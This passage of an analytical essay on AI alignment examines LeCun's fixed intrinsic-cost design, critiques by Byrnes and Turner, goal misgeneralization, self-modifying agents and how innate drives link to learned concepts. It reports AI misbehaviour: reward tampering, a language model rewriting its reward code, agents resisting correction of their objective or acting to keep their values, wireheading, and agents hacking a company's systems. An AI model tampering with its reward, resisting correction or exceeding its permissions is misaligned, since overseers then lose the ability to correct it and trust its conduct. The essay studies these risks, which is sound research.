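Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment, getting AI to pursue what people intend, may be hard partly because present systems lack the many opposing drives that animals have. They may be right, but the caribou and sugar examples show that having many drives does not prevent such failures.

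### A value that changes while the reward rule stays fixed

The difference between a reward function and a learned value is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that a light comes on, a learner goes to a tray, and it finds either food or nothing. Its reward r is 1 for food and 0 for an empty tray. V is its estimate of what the light is worth, and it starts at 0. After each visit, V changes by

0.1(r − V)

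so it moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. This is the same kind of learning that LeCun proposes for the critic, since a small step that reduces the squared error (r − V)² moves V towards r.

The tray contains food on the first 20 visits and is empty on the next 20. V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n rewarded visits, and each empty visit then multiplies it by 0.9.

| Visits completed | Latest reward | V |
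|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.11 |

The value the learner assigns to the light rises from zero, then falls most of the way back. The reward function stays the same from the first visit to the last, with food worth 1 and no food worth 0. Someone who watched only how the learner responded to the light might conclude that the learner's objective had changed twice.

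Now suppose that after the first 20 visits the learner goes to the tray only when V is above 0.5. It stops after six empty visits, when V is about 0.47. It then collects no more evidence, so V stays at 0.47 even if the food returns the next day. The learner's behaviour has changed for good, although its reward function would still score the food as 1 if the learner reached it. Mice that could flee to a shelter may similarly have missed evidence about the overhead shadow.

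An immutable intrinsic cost would therefore not keep a machine's values or behaviour constant, and LeCun does not want it to. A robot needs to be able to learn, for example, that a particular stove is now cold. But he does need the fixed cost to keep pulling the learned values back towards what the designers intended.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes accepts the general plan of an inborn cost with a learned critic because he thinks the brain has something like it. He objects that nobody knows what to put in that cost, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably produce a machine with dangerous aims.

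Some of the suggested drives give a machine reasons to seek control. If it minimises hunger, and people might fail to recharge it, it can do better by making sure they recharge it or by getting electricity without asking. Pain and curiosity raise the same problem. Removing these drives would not be enough, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. A curiosity drive may also be necessary for the machine to learn at all. LeCun and Manyika's interview supports this, since LeCun describes curiosity as acting where a prediction is uncertain and then correcting the model.

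The social drives are supposed to counterbalance this, but the cost may not capture what its designers meant. Byrnes guesses that people would label videos of the robot according to whether those around it seem happy, are praising it or are in pain. Engineers would then train a network on the labels, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The network would give high scores to whatever resembles the highly rated videos, so people drugged into constant gratitude might score extremely well. It is also unclear whether any fixed cost could refer to human welfare itself.

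The critic can also generalise wrongly. It learns from costs the machine has already incurred, but it has to predict the costs of plans that may be unlike anything the machine has experienced. Planning makes its mistakes more serious because the actor picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low only because the critic underestimated it.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of searching harder. Suppose that every available plan has a true cost of 10, and the critic's error for each is random with a standard deviation of 1. If the actor compares 10 plans, the best one will appear to cost about 8.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, it will appear to cost about 6.8. The true cost is still 10, so the extra search has found only larger errors. Real plans differ in quality and real errors are not independent, but a more powerful search always gives rare errors more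 chances to determine which plan the actor chooses.

Finally, the agent may seek the signal itself. A machine with a frozen network that scores human happiness might find that films of happy people lower its cost, then that films it has edited lower it further, and then that certain strange textures lower it most. People who tried to stop the film would be obstacles to lowering its cost.

Animals can do something similar when given the means. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had limited time each day to press for either food or brain stimulation, and some chose the stimulation and starved. AI researchers call the machine version wireheading.

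Byrnes does not think a machine with a reward function must end up this way, since he knows that heroin would feel good and does not try to get any. The researcher Alex Turner made a broader version of this point in 2022. He argued that reward changes a learner by strengthening whatever produced the reward, so the learner need not come to want reward itself. In the tray example, nothing in the rule for updating V gives the learner an interest in the number r. The danger is greater for a planner that understands how its cost module works and can predict the effect of interfering with it.

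Some evidence suggests that training can lead to such interference. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by flattering users or by altering a checklist of its own work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. The behaviour was rare and the researchers had built tasks that encouraged it, but they had not trained the model to edit that code.

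### LeCun's replies

In replies to his critics, LeCun treats safety as ordinary engineering. In a 2019 public debate with Stuart Russell and others, he argued that competent designers would include a way to add terms to a machine's objective when it did something bad they had not foreseen. He compared these additions to the education and laws that supplement people's inborn drives.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the first version of a cost will be wrong. But it conflicts with the later rule against outside modification, unless LeCun meant to exempt the designers. It also assumes that people will notice the problem in time and that the machine will let them make the change.

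LeCun has recently said much the same about real accidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without a person directing them. He called the incidents "totally preventable," said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents.

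LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have stopped the agents. But if the agents did exactly what people asked, and people did not want the result, the request failed to capture what people meant. This is Byrnes's objection, and it would apply equally to a request written into a cost module.

At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. If he is right about the pace, designers will have time to find and correct bad cost functions while the machines are still weak.

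The comparison with jets is partly helpful. Engineers made flying very safe without a complete theory of every possible failure, by testing parts to destruction and investigating crashes. Unlike a wing, though, a planner that minimises a flawed cost does something close to searching for the gap in its own specification, and the better it plans, the more likely it is to find that gap. LeCun has good grounds for saying that nobody has to build a bad cost module. Byrnes's point is that nobody has yet written down a good one, and the 2022 paper covers the social drives in only a few phrases.

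### When a correct reward produces the wrong goal

Two papers from 2022 are the standard early demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a learner acquires a wrong goal even from a correct reward function. In one, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must get through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they put it elsewhere, the agent usually jumped obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

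The reward function was correct throughout, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. During training, however, getting the coin and going to the far right led to the same actions, and the agent learned to go to the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels, the agent missed it less often in the test.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. Its reward function still penalised each error, but the agent was no longer learning from the penalties.

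Later researchers looked inside such agents and tried to prevent the failure. Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a network from the 2022 experiments that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity in those channels. The network had therefore learned several goals that applied in different circumstances, rather than replacing one goal with another.

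Tu Trinh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help when its internal activity suggested that it was in an unfamiliar situation. Help improved its results, but the agent tended to ask only after it had gone wrong. Their analysis suggested that the agent did not represent the coin. Training had never required it to tell the coin from the end of the level, and it could hardly notice that the coin was missing if it had never registered the coin in the first place.

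The most promising later result concerns the choice of training levels. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) compared standard training, which aims for a high average reward over many random levels, with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. On those levels, the intended goal and the accidental one are likely to lead to different actions. They proved that if training minimises the worst shortfall, this kind of misgeneralization cannot occur in their setting. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than standard training but did not always succeed. These methods also need the available levels to include some that separate the two goals.

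Most of these agents acted directly from a policy, like LeCun's robot in its fast mode. His slow mode, in which the robot plans, would help if the built-in cost could recognise coins, because the robot could then detect the moved coin in its predictions. Its critic could still fail, because a critic trained in the original levels could learn that the far right predicts low cost, which would hold until someone moved the coin.

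### Agents that can change their own objective

LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable by design, but a capable machine might find a way to alter it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most machines with goals would choose not to. He imagined an agent that loves books and is considering a change that would make it enjoy burning them. The agent refuses because a future in which it burns books is terrible by its present standards. The same reasoning would lead it to protect its objective from being changed by accident or by people.

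Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might value having a different objective for its own sake, or need the memory that its current objective occupies. It might also change its objective to influence others, for example by making itself want revenge so that its threats become believable.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues expressed the argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, an agent's action can include choosing its utility function for the next step. A utility function scores each course of events, so it serves as the agent's objective.

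Suppose Omohundro's agent can either keep its objective and continue looking after a library, or switch to an objective that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. If it switches, it will have no reason to do anything, so the library will decay. The scores per step are invented.

| Choice | Future scored by the present objective | Future scored by the objective it would then have |
|---|---|---|
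| Keep the objective | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Switch to the objective that always gives 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Everitt and colleagues compare three designs. A hedonistic agent scores each future by the objective it will have at that time. It gives 0.6 to keeping its objective and 1.0 to switching, so it switches. A realistic agent scores every future by its present objective and predicts that a new objective would change how it acts. It gives 0.6 to keeping its objective and 0.1 to switching, so it doesn't switch. An ignorant agent also uses its present objective, but it predicts its future actions as if a new objective couldn't affect them. It expects to look after the library either way, so it gives both choices 0.6. Because it is indifferent, it may switch by accident.

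Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on both parts of the realistic design. The agent has to judge the future by its present objective and foresee how a change would affect its behaviour. The proof also rests on the idealised assumptions that the agent chooses perfectly according to its beliefs and that its surroundings do not react to the modification itself. The second assumption rules out Omohundro's case of the believable threat, where the agent changes itself solely to influence how other people react.

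It also matters whether an agent chooses perfectly. Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed in 2021 that when agents make small errors in reasoning, being able to modify themselves can make their performance deteriorate exponentially over time, and can gradually misalign an agent that started with the right aims. Evidence from trained language models is mixed. Some have acted to keep their values when told that training would change them, but many others in similar tests have not.

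LeCun's machine resembles both the realistic agent and the ignorant agent. Like the realistic agent, it scores predicted states with its present cost when it plans. But its actor chooses a whole sequence of actions as though the machine were bound to carry them out, and the planning steps don't account for how a different cost would lead to different choices later. In this respect it resembles the ignorant agent, which does not guard its objective. A world model that included the machine's own future decisions would make it more like the realistic agent.

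The critic learns from the intrinsic costs that the machine has recorded. If the machine once interfered with its cost module or blocked a sensor, and the recorded cost fell, the critic would learn that such interference leads to low cost and would favour it in later plans, as a hedonistic agent would. The machine would then have a learned reason to attack the cost module, which its designers most wanted to protect, and only the physical barrier around the module would prevent it.

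A realistic agent poses the opposite risk, because it protects its objective whether or not the objective is good and so has a reason to resist designers who want to correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues returned to the problem in a 2021 paper on reward tampering and found a use for an agent that ignores how changes to its objective would affect its later behaviour. Such an agent has no incentive to stop its designers from changing its objective, as they would need to do under LeCun's plan to add missing terms.

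## Whether a fixed circuit can refer to a concept not yet learned

LeCun's cost module has to be complete before the machine starts to learn, but some of the drives he would put in it, such as empathy and submission to people, concern things the machine has not yet learned about. A new robot has no concept of a person. A newborn baby has no concept of death, family or cheating either, although most adults care about all three. In 2022 Turner argued that genes cannot directly wire a reaction to such a concept, because the concept does not exist when the wiring forms. Other researchers have since proposed ways an inborn circuit could still become connected to a learned concept.

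### A concept without an address

Turner began with a hypothetical case in which engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, and the engineers would like to write code that finds this concept in the network and counts the trees the AI believes exist. But they cannot write this code before training, because they cannot yet know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

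He then applied the same reasoning to the brain:

1. People learn concepts such as death during their lives and store them mainly in the cortex.
2. The fine wiring of the cortex is probably close to random at first, so the neurons that come to represent death differ from person to person.
3. Genes cannot specify a connection to particular neurons if the role of those neurons depends on later learning.
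4. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.

The cells that carry signals out of the eye, by contrast, have predictable positions, so genes could attach a detector for cute faces to them and let it trigger reward. Turner inferred that genes specify fairly simple things, such as the learning method, its settings in each brain region and some rewards tied to the senses. Caring about one's family would then develop from these, without any inborn circuit that detects thoughts about family.

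He summed up the possibilities as a three-way choice, of which at least one must be true:

- Genes do connect circuits to learned concepts, by a method that AI designers could copy.
- Genes do this by a method that AI designers could not copy.
- Genes cannot directly specify reactions to most of the concepts that matter to people.

Turner thought the last of these was correct, and that it would be useful to AI designers. People reliably come to care about one another even though, on his view, nothing in their genes can refer to the concept of another person, so designers might be able to shape a machine's values by similarly indirect means.

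### People born blind, and rewired ferrets

A fixed circuit might be able to refer to a concept not yet learned if concepts form in predictable places. If the brain always detects edges in one area and shapes in the next, perhaps the concept of a person always forms at a certain distance from both. Turner answered that people born blind use their cortex differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person. Blind people would then care less about others, but they do not.

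The evidence about blindness is less clear than this suggests. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned people born blind while they explored 3D-printed faces and other objects by touch. Faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in much the same area that responds to faces in sighted people. But such an area contains a huge number of neurons, and Turner needs only the weaker claim that genes cannot pick out the right ones. Byrnes, who defends this weaker claim, accepts that the concept of death might form within the same millimetre of cortex in most people. He doubts that it involves the same neurons, since cultures understand death differently and small children have no concept of it.

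The role of a piece of cortex can depend heavily on its input. From the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the cortex. The auditory cortex then received visual signals. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, and they formed a map similar to the one in visual cortex, though less orderly.

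In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, and showed the light only to the normal side. When they later showed it to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light, so the auditory cortex was now helping them see.

An inborn connection that treated all activity in that area as sound would have misclassified visual input in these animals. The experiments therefore support Turner's premise that learning and input shape what cortical cells represent, but they support his conclusion less directly because they concern lines and flashes of light, not abstract concepts. The untidy map also suggests that auditory cortex kept some of its own structure. In an ordinary ferret, sound always arrives in the same area, so genes could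 specify a connection to that area for something as broad as "a sound", but they would still have no way to specify a connection for "death".

### From 8% to 3%

Turner at first estimated a less than 4% chance that an inborn circuit detects thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he estimated about an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's critique of Lorenz. He quoted a summary that relied on Kuo's account of the chick's peck.

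Going from 8% to 3% divides the odds by about 2.8. To justify that change alone, the new evidence would have to be nearly three times as likely if genes lack access to concepts as if they have it. The pecking story is much weaker than that. By 1966, Hamburger's experiments had removed the main reason for believing Kuo's account. Even if Kuo had been right, pecking is a movement that requires no concept, so its origin is weak evidence about whether genes can access one. Lehrman's broader complaint, that calling a behaviour "innate" does not explain how it develops, is a good reason to ask Turner's question but does not support his answer.

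Turner has also argued that even promising candidates for hardwiring turned out not to be hardwired, and some ethology supports him. A gull chick would benefit from an inborn picture of its parent, but it hatches responding to a few crude cues and learns the rest. The chickens with quail brain tissue show that an inborn preference can be quite specific, but their preference was for a sound, and Turner allows for inborn reactions to sensory features. So 3% may be a reasonable figure, but Kuo's chicks were a poor reason for moving to it.

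### A crude detector that finds the learned concept

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, replied that evolution has repeatedly solved Turner's problem by a method he calls proxy matching. An inborn detector responds to something simple that usually accompanies the target, while the learning part of the brain forms a better representation of the target. Because the detector and the learned representation tend to be active together, the brain can connect the learned representation to the inborn reaction. The learned representation then triggers that reaction in place of the detector.

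The following example uses invented numbers. A young chick's brain has learned to recognise its mother, its siblings and the grass. An inborn detector responds to large moving things nearby. The table compares 100 moments when the detector is active with 100 when it is inactive.

| Learned pattern | Moments present while detector is active | Moments present while detector is silent | Difference |
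|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Siblings | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Grass | 20 | 30 | −10 |

A rule that strengthens the closest match will connect the concept "mother" to the following behavior. The detector only has to distinguish a hen from the few other things the chick meets in its first days. This is why Cannell uses imprinting as his model.

The chick experiments support his view that the detector and the memory are separate, but chicks that had lost the memory region still approached a hen, so the memory does not simply replace the detector.

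Turner's main objection is that a hen can be seen and heard, so imprinting doesn't raise the problem he described. He asked what simple feature could reliably pick out "this person is cheating me" and could not think of one. Cannell's answer is to build up to such concepts in stages. For jealousy, inborn cues of attractiveness would first attach a person's desire to someone in particular. Other detectors for gazes, smiles and laughter would then help identify when the desired person is attracted to a rival.

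According to the magazine Asterisk, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a computer model in which a chain of this kind works for a few steps. The model starts with a detector for one thing making another move. The mover is often a hand, so the detector supplies examples for learning to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so hands, together with an inborn face detector, then help the model learn to work out where someone is looking. But gaze is still something a learner can see, and nobody has extended the chain to a concept like cheating. Cannell's mechanism is well supported for things with a typical look or sound, but is a conjecture for other concepts.

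### Predictors that inborn signals train

Byrnes agrees with Turner about the difficulty, which he calls a symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks Byrnes is stupid. The remark stings, and he attributes this to an inborn drive to be liked and admired. But he learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and hints during his life, and the steering subsystem, which supplies the drive, has no concept of any of them.

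His solution is a set of small learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one reads activity across the learning subsystem and learns to predict one inborn signal, such as a flinch, goosebumps or crying. When the signal comes, the predictor strengthens the inputs that would have helped predict it and weakens the others. Genes can specify in advance where the predictor's output goes, even though its inputs depend on experience. The steering subsystem therefore does not have to find the concept of Rita, because a predictor has already translated her remark into something like "expect to feel disliked".

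Byrnes explains imprinting in the same way. For a few hours after hatching, a crude detector in the midbrain trains a "mother" predictor on whatever the bird is looking at. The training then stops permanently, and the predictor's output rewards the bird for staying close. He offers this as a sketch and says he has not read deeply on imprinting. The claim that training stops permanently is too strict, because chicks can form a second attachment, but the rest fits the evidence fairly well.

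A predictor also has to persist when its innate training signal is absent. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a large spider that a person has seen but can no longer see. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for the belief that one is somewhere in the room.

For example, suppose that a predictor adds two inputs, the sight of a spider and the belief that one is near. Whenever the person sees a spider, both inputs are present and the detector sends a signal of 1, so each input ends up with a weight of about 0.5. If the person then shuts their eyes but still believes the spider is near, the predictor gives 0.5 and the detector gives 0. If the brain treats that 0 as the right answer and corrects a tenth of the error each time, the weight on the belief falls to 0.17 after ten such occasions, and the person has largely learned to treat nearby spiders as harmless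 when their eyes are shut.

Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by letting a predictor's output cause the unpleasant feeling. The steering subsystem then sometimes uses the prediction in place of its own detector's output. A child's fear of strangers could work this way. By default, the child's inborn circuitry triggers fear when cues suggest an unfamiliar adult is near. If the stranger stays and plays, the fear subsides and the predictor learns to predict safety. At the next visit, the steering subsystem uses that prediction and the child stays calm.

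Predictors could also supply information about other people's feelings. A predictor that has learned to predict a flinch when its owner is punched will also respond a little when someone else is punched, because the two thoughts overlap. Byrnes calls this weak response a transient empathetic simulation. It gives the steering subsystem rough information about what another person feels but does not determine the reaction to it. Another person's pain can prompt sympathy, or pleasure if the person is an enemy.

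Asterisk's article on the theory cites two pieces of evidence for it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which fits the idea of many predictors with separate teaching signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the remembered song of an adult tutor. The songbird result bears more directly on Turner's question, because a reward signal depends on a song the bird had to learn. Neither result shows that people have a predictor for being disliked, and the article says the theory's details are far from validated.

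### The body as a link

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Turner's argument leaves out most of evolutionary history. Organisms controlled their growth, sought food and avoided danger long before any animal had a cortex, and some still do so without a nervous system. These control circuits were already there when larger learning brains evolved. They signal the body's state through interoception, the sense of internal states such as hunger or a racing heart.

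On Kulveit's account, the learning brain predicts these internal states just as it predicts sights and sounds. A concept that helps predict a racing heart therefore becomes connected to the circuits that control heart rate, as a by-product of ordinary learning. He points out that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response.

Turner conceded that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked what evidence shows that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also doubted that the circuits make love of family easier to explain.

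The sodium-deprived rats fit Kulveit's account well, since a new bodily need changed the value of a learned cue overnight. But the cue stood for salt, which has a taste and a direct effect on the body. The armed stranger is a harder case because, although bodily fear gives the thought its force, the person must first have learned that weapons injure people. Kulveit's account works best for concepts that regularly come with a distinct bodily state, and honesty, for example, has no obvious one. His account is compatible with Byrnes's account, since many of the signals Byrnes's predictors learn from are bodily reactions. The two differ mainly in how much of the teaching they attribute to the body and how much to inborn detectors of the outside world.

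### Why heritable values do not settle the question

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejected Turner's argument, along with the wider theory of human values that Turner was developing with Quintin Pope. Miller objected that genes build slightly different brains and natural selection keeps the ones that work, so genes never need to examine an adult brain. If Turner were right, Miller said, genes could not build a spine or a retina either.

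This comparison misses Turner's point. Chemical signals in a growing embryo can determine where a spine forms, but where a learned concept forms in the brain depends on the animal's later experience. Turner also accepts that selection can favour people who avoid death, and he asks what their genes build to make them do so.

Miller's other argument comes from twin studies. He cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 human traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49 and growing up in the same family usually had little effect. Political, religious and moral views are also moderately heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, whereas Miller argued that heritability should fall with age if genes supplied only a few crude rewards at birth and experience shaped everything else.

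Byrnes replied that he finds twin studies convincing and sees no conflict. If people are born with different reward functions, they will gradually find the ways of living and thinking that suit them. Someone born with a leaning that makes authoritarian ideas appealing cannot adopt those ideas before hearing them, so genetic influence on their politics may grow for decades. He also distinguished the reward function from the things a person comes to like. A person may be fond of a particular river, neighbour and brand of chocolate without having a gene for each.

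This is a good answer to the twin studies, because heritability does not show how genes lead to a value. But Byrnes admits that he does not know what kind of reward function would make someone receptive to authoritarianism, so he has shown that the findings are compatible with his view but has not explained them. A genetic difference that changed one abstract value and nothing else would be much stronger evidence for Miller's view.

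### Abnormal upbringing and changing concepts

All these mechanisms rely on experience to complete the connection, so an unusual upbringing can produce the wrong one. The chick that follows a box is the simplest case. Cannell gives a human example. People seldom feel attracted to those they grew up with, which normally prevents attraction between siblings, but siblings who grow up apart can become attracted to each other.

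The learner's concepts can also change after the connection has formed. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world and the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. He suggested translating the goal into the new model using the mapping that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible.

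Suppose a delivery robot divides a corridor into a near zone worth 0 and a far zone worth 1, then adopts a better map with three zones. If the middle zone behaves half like the old near zone and half like the old far one, translating the old values gives the new zones values of 0, 0.5 and 1. This works because both maps describe the same corridor. A goal about "people" could be much harder to translate. If a machine came to model the world in terms of cells or computations, matching the predictions of its old and new models would not determine whether a simulated person should count as a person.

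People mostly cope with such changes. For example, they still love their dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells. Pope explains this by saying that a person always has several overlapping ways of thinking about a dog, and seldom thinks of it as cells. It probably also helps that the dog looks, sounds and feels the same as before, so the inborn circuits keep responding to it.

The table applies both tests to each kind of connection.

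| Connection | If early experience is abnormal | If concepts later change |
|---|---|---|
| Wire to a fixed place in the cortex | Misses a concept that forms elsewhere | Responds to whatever that place now represents |
| Detector that a learned concept replaces | Attaches to the wrong thing | No detector remains to correct it |
| Predictor that stops learning | Keeps its early mistake | May read cells that now represent something else |
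| Predictor that keeps learning | Can recover if normal experience follows | Can adjust, but can also drift |
| Link through bodily states | Attaches to whatever accompanied the state | Survives if the new concept still predicts the state |

Every row in the table carries a risk, because a connection that stops learning cannot correct itself and one that keeps learning can move away from its original target. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, calls a version of this problem the value drift dilemma and says he is still struggling with it.

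### Wiring in empathy or submission

A designer implementing LeCun's guardrails in a machine can wire in a response to anything a sensor detects directly, but a response to anything else depends on what the machine learns.

| Guardrail | What a designer could wire directly | What would depend on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Do not injure people | Limits on speed and force, and a stop when something is too close | Telling a person from a coat on a chair, and foreseeing indirect harm |
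| Empathy | Responses to crying sounds or face-like shapes | Who has feelings, what they feel and what would help |
| Submission to people | A stop switch, or a check that a command comes from an authorised user | What the command means, and whether the machine has manipulated the person giving it |

A frozen network of the kind Byrnes expects in LeCun's cost module would not solve this, because it could not improve as the machine learned more about people.

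*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions* (Byrnes, 2026) points out a further difficulty with submission, which is that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence. A machine that must do what people want could change what they want, and nobody has found a principled way to separate manipulation from good advice. Honesty poses a similar problem. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same, because the reward function can respond only to detected lies.

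Byrnes nevertheless thinks human social drives are a promising place to start. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he looked for inborn circuits that could produce compassion and a sense of fairness, and he later described two rewards that designers might build into a machine. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to believe a friend thinks well of you. He has in mind a future machine that learns continually by reinforcement, as he believes the brain does, not today's language models.

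Sympathy Reward depends on recognising who can suffer. Byrnes thinks people start with inborn cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch, and that experience and culture then widen or narrow who counts. People can include too few or too many. For example, slave owners were indifferent to the people they enslaved, and a child may worry about a teddy bear. A machine could likewise ignore people, or spend resources that people need on toys.

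The reward also gives the learner a reason to make such mistakes. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a sympathetic person can feel better by helping or by looking away, and looking away is often easier. A machine that could direct its own attention would have the same choice.

Byrnes expects that a machine with only Sympathy Reward would maximise pleasure, for instance by strapping people to tables and giving them heroin, even if it recognised everyone correctly. He thinks Approval Reward counters this tendency in humans by making them proud to keep promises and respect others' wishes. But what they take pride in depends largely on the people around them. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that Approval Reward can sustain a norm but not start one, and Byrnes agreed that social patterns must first arise from other causes. The behaviour of a machine with Approval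 Reward would therefore depend heavily on whose approval it learned to care about.

It is also unclear whether Approval Reward would restrain a machine far more powerful than people. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A very capable machine might know that nobody could catch it. But he also notes that people can take pride in how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he wrote that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work in such a machine, but no proof that it would fail.

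He is surely right that the problem needs more work. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Choosing a reward function is also different from choosing the motivation the machine will end up with. A discussion of *Reward function design* points out that if designers could write the desired motivation perfectly in code, they could give it straight to the planner and would not need reinforcement learning.

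Engineers, unlike genes, can wait until a network has learned a concept and then look for it. Mini, Turner and colleagues did this on a small scale when they found the channels that tracked cheese in a maze. A designer might find a machine's concept of a person after training and connect a guardrail to it. That would avoid Turner's obstacle, which concerns only wiring done in advance, but the designer would have to recheck the connection whenever further learning changed the network.

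## Simulated evolution of reward functions in learning agents

Natural selection shaped animals' reward functions without foresight. Since about 1990, researchers have simulated this process with populations of agents that inherit a way of scoring events and learn under it for the rest of their lives. The experimenter can change the inherited scoring without changing the learner, or the reverse, which no biologist could do with animals.

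### Ackley and Littman's world

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman described a grid world containing plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Their agents sensed what was nearby in four directions and moved one cell at a time. An agent gained energy by eating plants, could hide from carnivores in trees, and died if it starved or took too much damage. Agents reproduced when they had collected enough energy, rather than being selected by a score.

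Each agent inherited two small neural networks. An evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number for how good its situation was, and an action network chose its moves. A life went as follows:

1. The genes set all the weights in the evaluation network, which never changed, and the starting weights of the action network.
2. At each step, the evaluation network scored the agent's situation.
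3. If the score had risen since the last step, the agent became more likely to repeat its last move in similar situations. If it had fallen, the agent became less likely to.
4. The action network chose the next move.
5. When the agent reproduced, its offspring received its genes with some mutation and mixing. They did not receive anything it had learned.

The evaluation network scores situations, such as being near a plant, and the agent learns from changes in the score. It therefore works more like a set of inborn values than a reward function.

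Ackley and Littman compared this arrangement with populations that could only evolve, populations that could only learn, and control populations that could do neither. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest before dying out. Those that could only learn came a close second, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

That order is surprising, since agents in the learning-only populations had evaluation networks that selection had never improved. Ackley and Littman attributed this to a good evaluation being much easier to get than a good set of actions. A single connection in the evaluation network can make being near plants count as good, but an action network needs separate connections for going north when the plant is north, south when it is south, and so on. If that holds more widely, it favors genes that specify what is good and leave the movements to learning.

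### Shielding

Learning can also protect harmful genes from selection, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding. Suppose an agent is born with a tendency to walk towards carnivores, but its evaluation network scores a nearby carnivore as bad. If the agent survives its first few meetings, it learns to keep away. It then leaves about as many offspring as an agent that was cautious from birth, so selection hardly acts against the tendency and it stays in the population.

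Over many generations, a behaviour that every agent used to learn can also become inborn, because learning takes time, mistakes can be fatal, and an agent that starts with the right move has an advantage. Ackley and Littman looked for this in one long-lived population by measuring how fast different genes changed. Selection removes most mutations in a gene that matters, so such a gene changes slowly. For roughly the first 600,000 steps, the genes for evaluating plants as good changed more slowly than the genes for moving towards plants at birth. Later, the genes for moving towards plants changed more slowly. The agents now approached plants without having to learn to, and the evaluation their ancestors had learned from had become less important.

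A good inborn policy can shield a deteriorating evaluation from natural selection. Agents in such a population would keep eating well while their inherited standard for "good" drifted, and the damage would show only when they had to learn something new. The evaluation network could therefore change across generations even though it stayed fixed during each agent's life.

### Hinton and Nowlan's needle in a haystack

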